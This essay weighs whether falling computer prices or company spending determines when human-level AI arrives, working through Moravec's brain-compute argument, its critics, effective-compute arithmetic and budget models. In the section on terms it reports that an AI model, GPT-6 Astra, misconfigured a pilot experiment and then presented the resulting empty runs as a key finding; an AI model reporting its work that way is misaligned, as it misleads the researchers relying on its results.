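# Whether consumer hardware trends or market incentives determine when human-level AI arrives

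## What the question asks and how the inputs are measured

Human-level AI is a system that can do nearly all the mental work people do about as well as they do. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about what will determine when one arrives. Computers have become cheaper for decades, and more recently companies have begun to spend very large sums on AI. Forecasters who expect cheaper computers to set the pace will watch computer prices, while those who expect company spending to set it will watch company accounts, and the dates they predict can differ by more than a decade.

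On the first view, human-level AI arrives once a computer that can do as much calculation as the brain becomes affordable, because software with similar abilities needs similar computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known version of this view in 1998.

On the second view, human-level AI arrives when someone finds it worth paying for. A firm that expects large profits doesn't have to wait until a household can afford a machine that runs it. The firm can buy ten thousand machines, hire people to find better methods, or order chips built for AI. The arrival date might therefore hardly change even if home computers stopped improving.

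Both views assume that computing power matters, but people dispute how much. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, an essay for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Grace (2015) described two extremes. At one extreme, if the brain relies on simple methods, the first team to gather enough hardware and put modest effort into software would immediately get human-level AI. At the other, if the brain depends on undiscovered algorithms, no realistic amount of hardware would make up for the missing ideas. Grace placed most possibilities between these extremes, where hardware and software both help.

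### The terms

Human-level AI, as defined above, is a demanding standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading AI models the regular work of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, allowed those models too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. A human-level system would notice, as a competent researcher would, that the set-up had caused the empty runs.

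Other writers use a less demanding definition. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches most human experts at most mental work that people can do on a computer. Mollick points out that this leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, as well as most actual jobs, in which computer work is one task among many. Anyone who uses his definition will expect an earlier date than they would under a stricter one, whatever they believe about hardware or market incentives.

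Consumer hardware means computers and chips made for the general public, such as graphics cards for video games. The main part of a graphics card is a GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The AI chips in a data centre do similar arithmetic, but they cost tens of thousands of dollars each and are not intended for households.

Market incentives are the profits that firms and investors expect from AI, which determine how much they spend on building it. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute (calculation for training and running AI) and related infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A private company can sustain such spending only as long as customers pay or investors expect them to. A government could also buy the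 same chips for defence or prestige, but its spending would not be driven by market incentives.

Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation the model does each time someone uses it. Epoch AI's staff now have Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 make some of their basic charts. Anthropic trained the model before releasing it, and each chart takes a little inference. The older comparisons between computers and brains mostly concern inference. Grace calculated that, if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, renting an equally powerful computer cost about $3 an hour in 2015. That price covers running a brain-sized program but not the training needed to produce a useful one.

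### One formula for three inputs

Effective compute is the amount of calculation adjusted for the quality of the methods that use it. It has three parts:

effective compute = money spent × calculation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Calculation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Price-performance is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency compares how much calculation different training methods need to reach the same result. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the calculation, efficiency has doubled, and each FLOP does as much as two did before. The formula is true by definition.

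Since the inputs multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training a model at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. The next year it spends three times as much, a dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOP, and better methods double efficiency. (These numbers are invented; the measured rates differ.) Effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 2, or ninefold. Adding the three increases of 200%, 50% and 100% would instead give 350%, which is growth of only 4.5 times. After a second such year, effective compute is 81 times its starting level.

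Analysts compare logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to work out how much each input contributed to this growth. In this example, money contributed half, because the logarithm of 3 is half the logarithm of 9. Algorithms contributed about 32% and cheaper calculation about 18%.

Consumer hardware and market incentives can affect the formula's inputs, though neither is itself an input. Sales of home computers can raise calculation per dollar if they fund the development of better chips, but data-centre customers fund that development too. Through this route, the consumer market therefore accounts for at most the whole improvement in price-performance, and its actual share may be far smaller. Expected profits most directly affect money spent. They can also raise the other two inputs, because firms that expect to earn from AI hire researchers to improve algorithms and commission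 chips that do more calculation per dollar.

Older writing gives computer speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which has no exact equivalent in FLOP per second. Grace converted between the two with a rule of thumb based on past machines. She thought this was precise enough because, by her estimate, calculation became ten times cheaper about every four years, so an error of a factor of two shifts a predicted date by little more than a year.

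During inference, a chip serving a finished model may spend much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips, and a count of FLOP does not capture this delay. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that takes memory and communication into account. By this measure, capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks step by step, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Spending figures are also an imperfect measure. A larger compute bill does not prove that a developer did a larger training run, because the bill can also cover experiments and inference for paying customers.

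### When an input determines the date

An input determines the date of human-level AI if changing that input alone would move the date a lot. More than one input can meet this test, and an input can meet it in one decade but not the next.

The invented numbers above illustrate how the test works. Suppose human-level AI needed a thousand times today's effective compute. In each row after the first, one input stays at its present level while the others keep growing.

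| Change | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9× | 3.1 |
| Calculation per dollar stops improving | 6× | 3.9 |
| Algorithmic efficiency stops improving | 4.5× | 4.6 |
| Yearly spending stops growing | 3× | 6.3 |

In this hypothetical world, a halt in spending growth would double the wait, while a halt in chip progress would add less than nine months, so spending would affect the date far more. With other growth rates, chip progress could matter more, so resolving the dispute depends on measuring both rates.

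Grace's essay offers a less artificial example. Moravec assumed that human-level machines would make economic sense once they cost about $1,000. Grace expected someone to build one by the time it cost about $1 million, since a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth roughly that much. The two thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, or three tenfold drops in price. If each drop takes four years, raising the price buyers will pay from $1,000 to $1 million brings the date forward by twelve years with no change in technology. The date also depends on the price trend, since the same gap would take twenty-four years if each drop took eight.

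The computing speed needed to emulate a brain, which neither consumers nor investors control, changed Grace's dates even more. She used three estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second depending on how much biological detail matters. With the lowest estimate, the hardware would compete with a person paid $100 an hour in about 2027, and with the highest in about 2055, so uncertainty about this input alone shifts the date by about 28 years.

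Something can be necessary for human-level AI without determining when it arrives. Every AI laboratory needs keyboards, but cheaper keyboards would bring human-level AI no closer. The same could become true of computing power if it were plentiful and the missing ingredient were an idea. Grace noted that if the world had clearly passed human-level hardware and nothing had happened, one could rule out that hardware was overwhelmingly important. Her price of $3 an hour for Moravec's estimate suggests that the world had passed it by 2015. However, her prices for the three higher estimates started at $100,000 an hour, so the evidence from that year could not settle the matter.

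An input can also rise alongside AI without driving it. Home computers and data-centre chips both improve when factories learn to make smaller transistors, the tiny switches in chips. A chart of home-computer prices would then track AI progress even if nobody had ever trained a model on a home computer. The test is whether AI would keep its pace if the public stopped buying new computers but factories kept improving chips for data centres. If it would, the shared factories explain why the two trends match.

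Holding the other inputs fixed is harder in practice than in theory, because a change in one input can change the others. Cheaper computation may lead a firm to spend more, because each dollar buys a better model, and a better algorithm may attract customers whose payments fund the next data centre. A full account of when human-level AI arrives should include these indirect effects, but the test separates them from the direct effect to avoid counting the same growth twice.

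### Where AI stood in late 2026

Growth in effective compute matters only for the abilities it brings. Epoch AI tracks these with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150. Equal gains should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but it has no maximum and no mark for human level, so extending the trend can't give a date for human-level AI. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular tests, which inflates the score.

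Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature gained 6 points a year. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 stood at 166 in October 2026, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Yet the same generation of models could not do Epoch AI's own work. Hong and colleagues graded them as they would grade employees, and the best two, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work either needed revision or deserved rejection. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest leaders on the index, and again none met the standard. A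 pass would still fall short of human-level AI, because the tasks come from a single employer. Brand and Burnham (2026) also warned in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on well-defined, self-contained tasks would not imply that AI could automate whole professions. The remaining distance may nonetheless be short. In One Useful Thing, Mollick rates Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI by his narrower definition. In February 2026 AI failed every task that Anson Ho, an Epoch AI researcher, gave it from his own job, but he expects that to change by the end of the decade.

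## Moravec's argument that AI keeps pace with affordable computers

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power for human-level AI in the 2020s. He worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, and much of his evidence comes from robot vision. He wrote for a popular audience and didn't lay the argument out in steps, but it has four premises:

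1. The human brain does about as much work as a computer running at 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.
2. AI improves as individual AI programs get more computing power.
3. The power a program gets is what an ordinary research budget can buy.
4. Nobody will tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so human-level machines will make economic sense only when they cost about $1,000.

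Moravec arrived at a date by extending the trend in computer performance. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and apparently every 12 months in the late 1990s. An AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS to work with, so it needed 200,000 times more, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 if capacity doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years. His forecast of the 2020s therefore allowed for some slowing from the late-1990s pace.

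The journal published comments from other researchers along with Moravec's answers. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) complained that Moravec hadn't tried to anticipate objections, and the other commentators raised several.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec began with a part of the nervous system whose job he could compare with a program's. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement. A million nerve fibres lead from it to the brain, and each reports on its own small patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs need about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a computer that matched the retina would need:

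1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimates that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is for an efficient program that does the brain's job. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He assumed that a program could reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons achieves together without copying each one. As a check, he noted that the chess computer Deep Blue, which he rated at a thirtieth of this 100 million MIPS figure, had beaten the world champion.

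The weak step is multiplying by 100,000, which assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina. Anders Sandberg objected in the peer commentary that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing in the same space. He also thought it wrong to compare volumes. He put the retina at 10⁸ neurons and the brain at 10¹¹ to 10¹², a ratio of only 1,000 to 10,000. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his neuron ratio yields 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which implies that the figure was too large.

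Sandberg's other estimate was higher. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them, each carrying 100 signals per second. If each signal takes one instruction to handle, matching the brain requires 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

In his reply, Moravec defended volume as a measure of computing. He argued that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favour whichever arrangement computes more in a given space. He rejected counting signals because some structures need many more signals than others to reach the same result. He was less sure that the retina was typical. Because vision is so important, evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computing into the retina, which would make his estimate too high. But the retina also has to be transparent, which may have limited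 its computing and made the estimate too low.

Moravec's own results had depended on this choice. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he scaled up by number of neurons for his 1988 book *Mind Children* and got 10¹³ operations per second. Switching to volume raised the estimate tenfold. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he used weight, putting the retina's processing layer at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times that. He then rounded the result back up to 100 million MIPS.

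Later estimates have mostly been higher. Ray Kurzweil's was 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. By Grace's conversion, Moravec's 100 million MIPS equals about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, roughly a thirtieth of Carlsmith's central figure. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every four years, as Grace estimated in 2015, a thirtyfold error delays the hardware by about six years. The gap between Sandberg's two calculations, a factor of 10,000, corresponds to 16 years. The first premise is therefore accurate enough for a forecast in decades, provided that prices keep falling at that rate.

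### Thirty years at one MIPS

For the second premise, that AI improves as its programs get more computing power, Moravec relied on a history of the machines researchers used.

| Period | Typical machine for AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
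| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs gained almost no computing power. Funding shrank, and researchers used the savings from cheaper computers to equip more people. After 1990 the price of a typical machine stopped falling and its speed began to rise. AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, and Moravec's slide *AI's Sudden Boil* puts them at 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

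AI disappointed people during the decades when it ran on 1-MIPS computers, but it began to work in the 1990s. Programs learned to read printed text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. Moravec could match skills in his own field to computer speeds. A vision program can follow a white line with 1 MIPS, a complex grey patch (as a guided missile does) with 10 MIPS, and a road with 100 MIPS. More power also made new methods practical. The good text-reading programs of the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. At 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

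The history fits the premise, but methods and data also improved in the 1990s. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. With only one long period of stagnation followed by one period of progress, we can't separate the effect of faster machines from that of better methods and more data.

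Wlodzislaw Duch, another contributor to the peer commentary, was surprised by how much Moravec emphasized speed. The Fifth Generation project, a large AI programme of the 1980s, had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, but it achieved little. Duch thought that speed was necessary but that a machine also needed the right structure, including ways to represent complex knowledge and common sense. Moravec answered that most AI researchers still underrated scale. A mouse can't achieve human intelligence, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and he estimated that computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument that human-level AI needs a powerful computer, which Duch had already granted, but it doesn't establish that a powerful enough computer is sufficient.

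The dispute was by then more than twenty years old. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, had argued that computers were a million times too weak. He compared AI to flight, where even a crude aircraft will fly with a powerful enough engine, and engineers can refine it afterwards. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more power. He also thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if someone programmed them well enough, but allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

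McCarthy argued that a slow computer can do the same calculation as a fast one if it has enough time and memory. By Moravec's figures, a new machine of 1976 would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, to process one picture as fully as the human visual system does. If computing power was all they lacked, researchers should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision at that speed, but they couldn't because nobody knew what program to run.

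Moravec's best answer is that researchers find the right program by trial and error, and someone who waits nine hours for each picture can try very few ideas. In his 1976 essay, he argued that more computing power would let people settle by experiment which of several impractical schemes worked best. In the 1998 paper, he noted that some of the most demanding vision programs took about an hour per task at 10 MIPS, and that for much larger experiments "research careers are too short". If he is right, computing power sets the pace of AI partly by setting the pace of research, and whoever can pay for more computing power will find better methods sooner.

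### Who pays, and how much

The third premise says that AI gets the computing power that ordinary research budgets can buy. The 1-MIPS decades support it, but they are also evidence for the importance of money. The price of 1 MIPS fell from millions of dollars to $1,000, while the amount spent on each researcher's machine fell by about as much, so the two changes cancelled out. In 1990, $1 million would have bought a thousand of the personal computers in the last row of the table. AI programs stayed slow because spending per program collapsed while chips improved. (Hanson asked whether the typical researcher's machine was even the right one to look at, or whether the largest mattered more.)

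Moravec himself listed exceptions. Computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers because the matches brought publicity. Oil exploration and intelligence gathering had regular access to the largest computers because of their "high return on investment". The premise therefore holds only for research that nobody expects to profit from. Anthropic's compute bill, nearly $10 billion in a single quarter, is far larger than the research budgets Moravec described.

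Even in 1998, Moravec applied the limit mainly to running a human-level program on a cheap computer, not to producing the program. He expected manufacturers to train robots on big computers, perhaps supercomputers with 1,000 times the power of the one inside each robot, and then copy the results into the robots.

The fourth premise explains why human-level AI wouldn't appear first on supercomputers. The largest machines of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected those of 2008 to have more than enough power to match a brain. But he thought their owners would keep them for physics simulations, which had no cheaper substitute, rather than use them to imitate human intelligence "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

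David Villa replied in the peer commentary that $20 million would be well spent just to prove that human-level AI was possible, since governments spend far more on testing theories in particle physics. He added that if $20 million bought something close to human intelligence, $30 million or $40 million might buy a machine that went beyond it and could help to design cheaper and better ones.

Moravec answered that the true cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people believed it would pay off. He also saw little to gain from hurrying, because computer power grew exponentially with time but only linearly with money. If the price of computing halves every year, ten times the budget saves a little over three years. He preferred to work patiently towards AI around 2020. This reasoning is sound for a single increase in the budget but fails if budgets also grow exponentially.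 A thousandfold increase saves ten years even if prices halve every year, and more if they fall more slowly. Moravec saw that such growth might happen if household and industrial robots became a mass market. He wrote that "market forces will then generate investment dwarfing any government program".

The $1,000 threshold is the least supported number in the paper. Moravec reasoned that a machine must cost less than the person it replaces, then offered $1,000 as an example without calculating what a person's work is worth. Grace calculated that a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. Buyers would pay far more than $1,000, so she put the threshold at about $1 million. Moravec also compared the supercomputer with a single human worker, although he noted elsewhere in the paper that a trained program can be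 copied into any number of machines, which means the owner of the first human-level program could sell it many times over.

### The forecasts from 1974 to 2008

Moravec published versions of this forecast for more than thirty years. The table's 1988 row follows the wording of *Mind Children*. The other rows rely on the 1998 paper, his 2004 account and the 2008 article, which Scientific American put online in 2009.

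| Forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | No new estimate | A supercomputer | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
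| | | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A home computer costing about $1,000 | Before 2030 |
| 2004 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |
| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | A personal computer | In 20 to 30 years |

Moravec's forecast for human-level AI became famous for following computer prices, but between 1974 and 1998 it slipped from the mid-1980s to the 2020s, mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to spend heavily on AI. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold in that time, and the sum he expected anyone to spend fell by a factor of a few million. He explained that by the end of the 1970s he could see there would be no Apollo programme for AI, and that by the mid-1980s even one supercomputer seemed too much to hope for.

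The hardware forecasts have held up fairly well. In 2004 Moravec reported that several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations per second, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. That was cheaper and earlier than the 1988 forecast for supercomputers.

Moravec's forecasts of what robots would do were much too early, even though robotics was the field he knew best. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expected a thousandfold increase in computer power to make reptile-like robots possible within a decade. By 1998 he had moved this to 2010. In 2008 he still expected that, by 2010, human-sized robots with the mental power of a lizard, which he put at 20,000 MIPS, would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. A few high-end desktop computers already had 50,000 MIPS in 2008, but in 2010 no household could buy a robot that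 did all these chores.

### The dispute over the 1988 forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, used Moravec's forecast to criticize every forecast that starts from biology. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, imagined a conversation in which the Moravec of 1988 estimates the brain's computing power, looks up when supercomputers will match it, and announces that strong AI, meaning AI of human ability, will arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky granted that the supercomputers arrived more or less on schedule, but strong AI did not.

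Readers who checked the book disputed this account in the comments. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted the sentence he took to be Yudkowsky's source. In it, Moravec wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec's overall prediction was that AI would transform the world sometime between those years, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, skimmed the book and found predictions that personal computers would match the brain in 40 years, or about 2028, and that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years.

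The writer Gwern Branwen similarly argued that Moravec's 1998 paper gave a date for cheap hardware, which it treated as a precondition for research that would then take more time. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought the dialogue to some extent attacked a straw man. He accepted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts and that the slowdown in the fall of computer prices had surprised him. But an AI boom that relied on enormous amounts of computing had come at roughly the scale Moravec had indicated, and Shulman considered this a good result for such a hard problem.

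Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised a wrong argument between 1988 and 1998, after ten years had made it look less likely. The quoted sentence counts against this, because the 2030 date for a personal computer already appeared in 1988. Moravec's own memory was also imperfect, since in 2004 he recalled that the book had predicted a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. But Moravec did not predict human-level AI in 2010 in any of these versions, so the dialogue's critics are right on that point.

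But Yudkowsky's general argument doesn't depend on the date. He held that the arrival of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a chart for the first and nothing comparable for the other two. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines may differ from brains as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy.

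The analogy goes too far, because computing power had at least roughly tracked what vision and speech programs could do, and nobody has shown anything similar for watts. But it does expose the gap that McCarthy found in 1976. The brain's estimated computing power is enough for the brain's own methods, but engineers may need much more until they find methods as good, or less if they find better ones.

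### A gaming card with the speed of a brain

Consumer hardware reached Moravec's figure in the 2020s, at about the price he named. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080, a gaming card released in 2020 for $699, has a published speed of about 30 trillion FLOP per second, which equals 100 million MIPS by Grace's conversion. If one FLOP is instead counted as one instruction, the RTX 5090 reached the figure in 2025, with a speed of about 105 trillion FLOP per second. It launched at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. Moravec's earlier forecast was therefore more accurate than his more cautious one from 2008, when he expected the match between 2028 and 2038.

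The RTX 5090 matches Moravec's estimate for the brain only in speed. He also estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, or one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. Moravec warned that a computer with too little memory for its speed seems fast but can run only small programs. A graphics card also reaches its published speed only when thousands of its circuits do similar arithmetic at once, whereas his MIPS ratings came from tests of ordinary programs.

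The cards show that Moravec could extend a price trend across a quarter of a century. They are weaker evidence that cheap hardware brings human-level AI, because no such system yet runs on a gaming card or any other hardware. The best models of 2026 arrived in the decade he named, as his second premise would suggest. But their developers trained them in data centres, on budgets that his third and fourth premises ruled out, so the spending could equally explain the timing.

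Moravec wrote in Scientific American that he would be proved wrong if computers had enough power to match the whole brain but still lacked some human or animal skills, because brains must then have some fundamental ability that computers lack. A gaming card has too little memory to test this well, but a data centre has many thousands of faster chips, and the models that run there still can't do a researcher's ordinary work to a professional standard. This is evidence against any version of the argument in which matching the brain's power is enough by itself. It doesn't yet suggest that computers lack a fundamental ability, since the models are still improving quickly and Moravec never said how long programmers would need once they had the hardware.

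## Whether the typical researcher's computer or the largest one matters

Moravec's history of AI tracked the power of the computers that ordinary researchers used. Hanson asked whether progress depends on that typical machine or on the largest one in the field. If the typical machine matters, he wrote, a funder could greatly speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. If the largest matters, Moravec needed to show how powerful AI's best computers had been between 1960 and 1990, which he hadn't done.

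The distinction affects what determines when human-level AI arrives. An ordinary research budget changes little from year to year, so the typical researcher's computer improves mainly because computers get cheaper. The power of the largest computer also depends on how much somebody is willing to spend.

Moravec replied that AI researchers could not have afforded a supercomputer even by pooling decades of funding. Most supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. A few AI laboratories owned a large parallel computer, the Connection Machine, but it ran his robot program no faster than two desktop workstations. He accepted that moving all AI computers to 1% of the sites would have given each researcher there a hundred times as much computing power, "about a seven year advantage". But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%.

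Hanson pointed out that the plan would work even with this cut. If 1% of the researchers share 10% of the money, each still has ten times as much as before. By Moravec's reckoning, that is worth more than three years, so he needed another reason to keep the other 99% of researchers.

Hanson gave a possible reason when he objected that Moravec's best evidence came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computer speed was the main obstacle, and had chosen fields where they thought programs lacked knowledge. If people have to supply that knowledge, dismissing those people slows the work however powerful the computers are. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster computers would help to collect the knowledge,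 Moravec conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, something else would hold them back. He still thought that computing set the pace in 1998.

### Four ways to spend $200 million

Moravec then built a small model. It assumes that a researcher and a fully supported workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. In the scenario with 1,000 researchers, the budget is $200 million a year, and their workstations become powerful enough in about year 20. The other scenarios have fewer researchers with bigger machines.

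Moravec underestimated how much computing each remaining researcher could have. If 500 researchers leave, the remaining 500 cost $50 million, which leaves $150 million for computers, or $300,000 per researcher. That buys each of them three times the original computing, but Moravec gave them only twice as much because he divided the original $100 million computer budget among fewer people without adding the dismissed researchers' pay.

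| Researchers | Computing each, by Moravec's figures | Human-level AI | Computing each, if the whole budget is spent | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | Year 20 | 1× | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2× | Year 19 | 3× | Year 18.4 |
| 125 | 8× | Year 17 | 15× | Year 16.1 |
| 10 | 100× | Year 14 | 199× | Year 12.4 |

The correction at most doubles the amount of computing, so it brings the date forward by at most a year, apart from Moravec's rounding. It makes Hanson's plan look slightly better than Moravec realised.

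These dates assume that fewer people can still make all the necessary discoveries. The thousand researchers put in a combined 20,000 years of work by year 20, while the ten put in 140 by year 14. Moravec didn't believe ten people could make enough attempts. He saw AI research as a search by trial and error, like the evolution of the brain, and thought it was moving about ten million times faster than evolution because hundreds of thousands of people contributed. He thought many of their contributions depended on luck, which in turn depended on "having enough lottery tickets".

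The ten researchers would have at least as much computing in total as the thousand, so they could run just as many experiments, but they would have too few people to think of them and understand the results. Moravec's objection therefore holds only if ideas are scarcer than computing, which is hard to reconcile with his view that computing sets the pace.

Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of attempts needed, the cost of each, and how the number of attempts varies with the number of researchers. He wrote that a production function would be better still, meaning a formula for the rate of successful attempts given the number of researchers and the power of their machines. Researchers could use that formula and a forecast of hardware prices to work out the best research plan. He added that if adding workers never lowered their productivity, the best plan would be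 to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

### What a larger budget is worth in years

Moravec's seven-year figure is one case of a general rule. Suppose human-level AI needs computing that costs C dollars today, and the price halves every T years. After t years the cost is C × 2^(−t/T). A project with a budget of B dollars can therefore afford it after

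t = T × log₂(C/B) years.

If the budget is k times as large, the wait shortens by T × log₂(k), where T is the time the price of computing takes to halve. Each doubling of the budget therefore shortens the wait by T, and a hundredfold increase shortens it by about 6.6T, because 2^6.6 is about 100.

| Price of computing | Ten times the money | A hundred times | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year (Moravec's model) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
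| Falls tenfold every four years (Grace's estimate) | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Halves every 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 16.6 years | 24.9 years |

Slower hardware progress makes a project's budget matter more. When computing prices fall quickly, a poor project can catch up with a rich one by waiting a few years. If prices stopped falling, a project that couldn't afford the computing today would never be able to afford it on the same budget.

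Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more calculation per dollar each year, so the price of a given amount of calculation halves every 2.6 years. At that rate, a project with 100 times the typical researcher's budget can afford a given amount of calculation more than 17 years earlier.

The rule assumes that a large buyer pays the same price per calculation as a small one. In 2026 the hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30%, and Epoch AI thinks heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. A rise of that size cancels about a year of normal improvement. The rule also estimates only when the hardware will be available, so it overstates how much sooner spending would bring human-level AI if the necessary discoveries come after the hardware.

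### Why nobody paid for a crash programme

In the peer commentary, David Villa suggested seeking new money for a supercomputer rather than taking other researchers' money, which avoided the political problem. If $20 million bought 3 million MIPS, in line with Moravec's figures for supercomputers, a computer matching the brain would have cost about $670 million in 1998. With prices halving every year, it would have cost $20 million about five years later.

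Moravec compared AI with atomic physics to explain why funders saw no return in it. Atomic physics received little support before the Second World War because it seemed an eccentric interest. The money went to chemists, since gas and explosives had mattered in the previous war, and this changed only with the atomic bomb. Governments funded AI lavishly in the 1960s, paying for work on automatic translation, managing nuclear war and, in the Soviet Union, managing the economy. But computers were then far too weak for even this money to make up the difference. By 1998 computers were much closer to being powerful enough, but funders had lost interest.

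Moravec hoped for a mass market for robots. In his replies to Hanson, he also imagined that Microsoft or another company might greatly increase its researchers' computing power. Competing firms would then find the best balance between more computing power and more researchers, or "faster typewriters and more monkeys".

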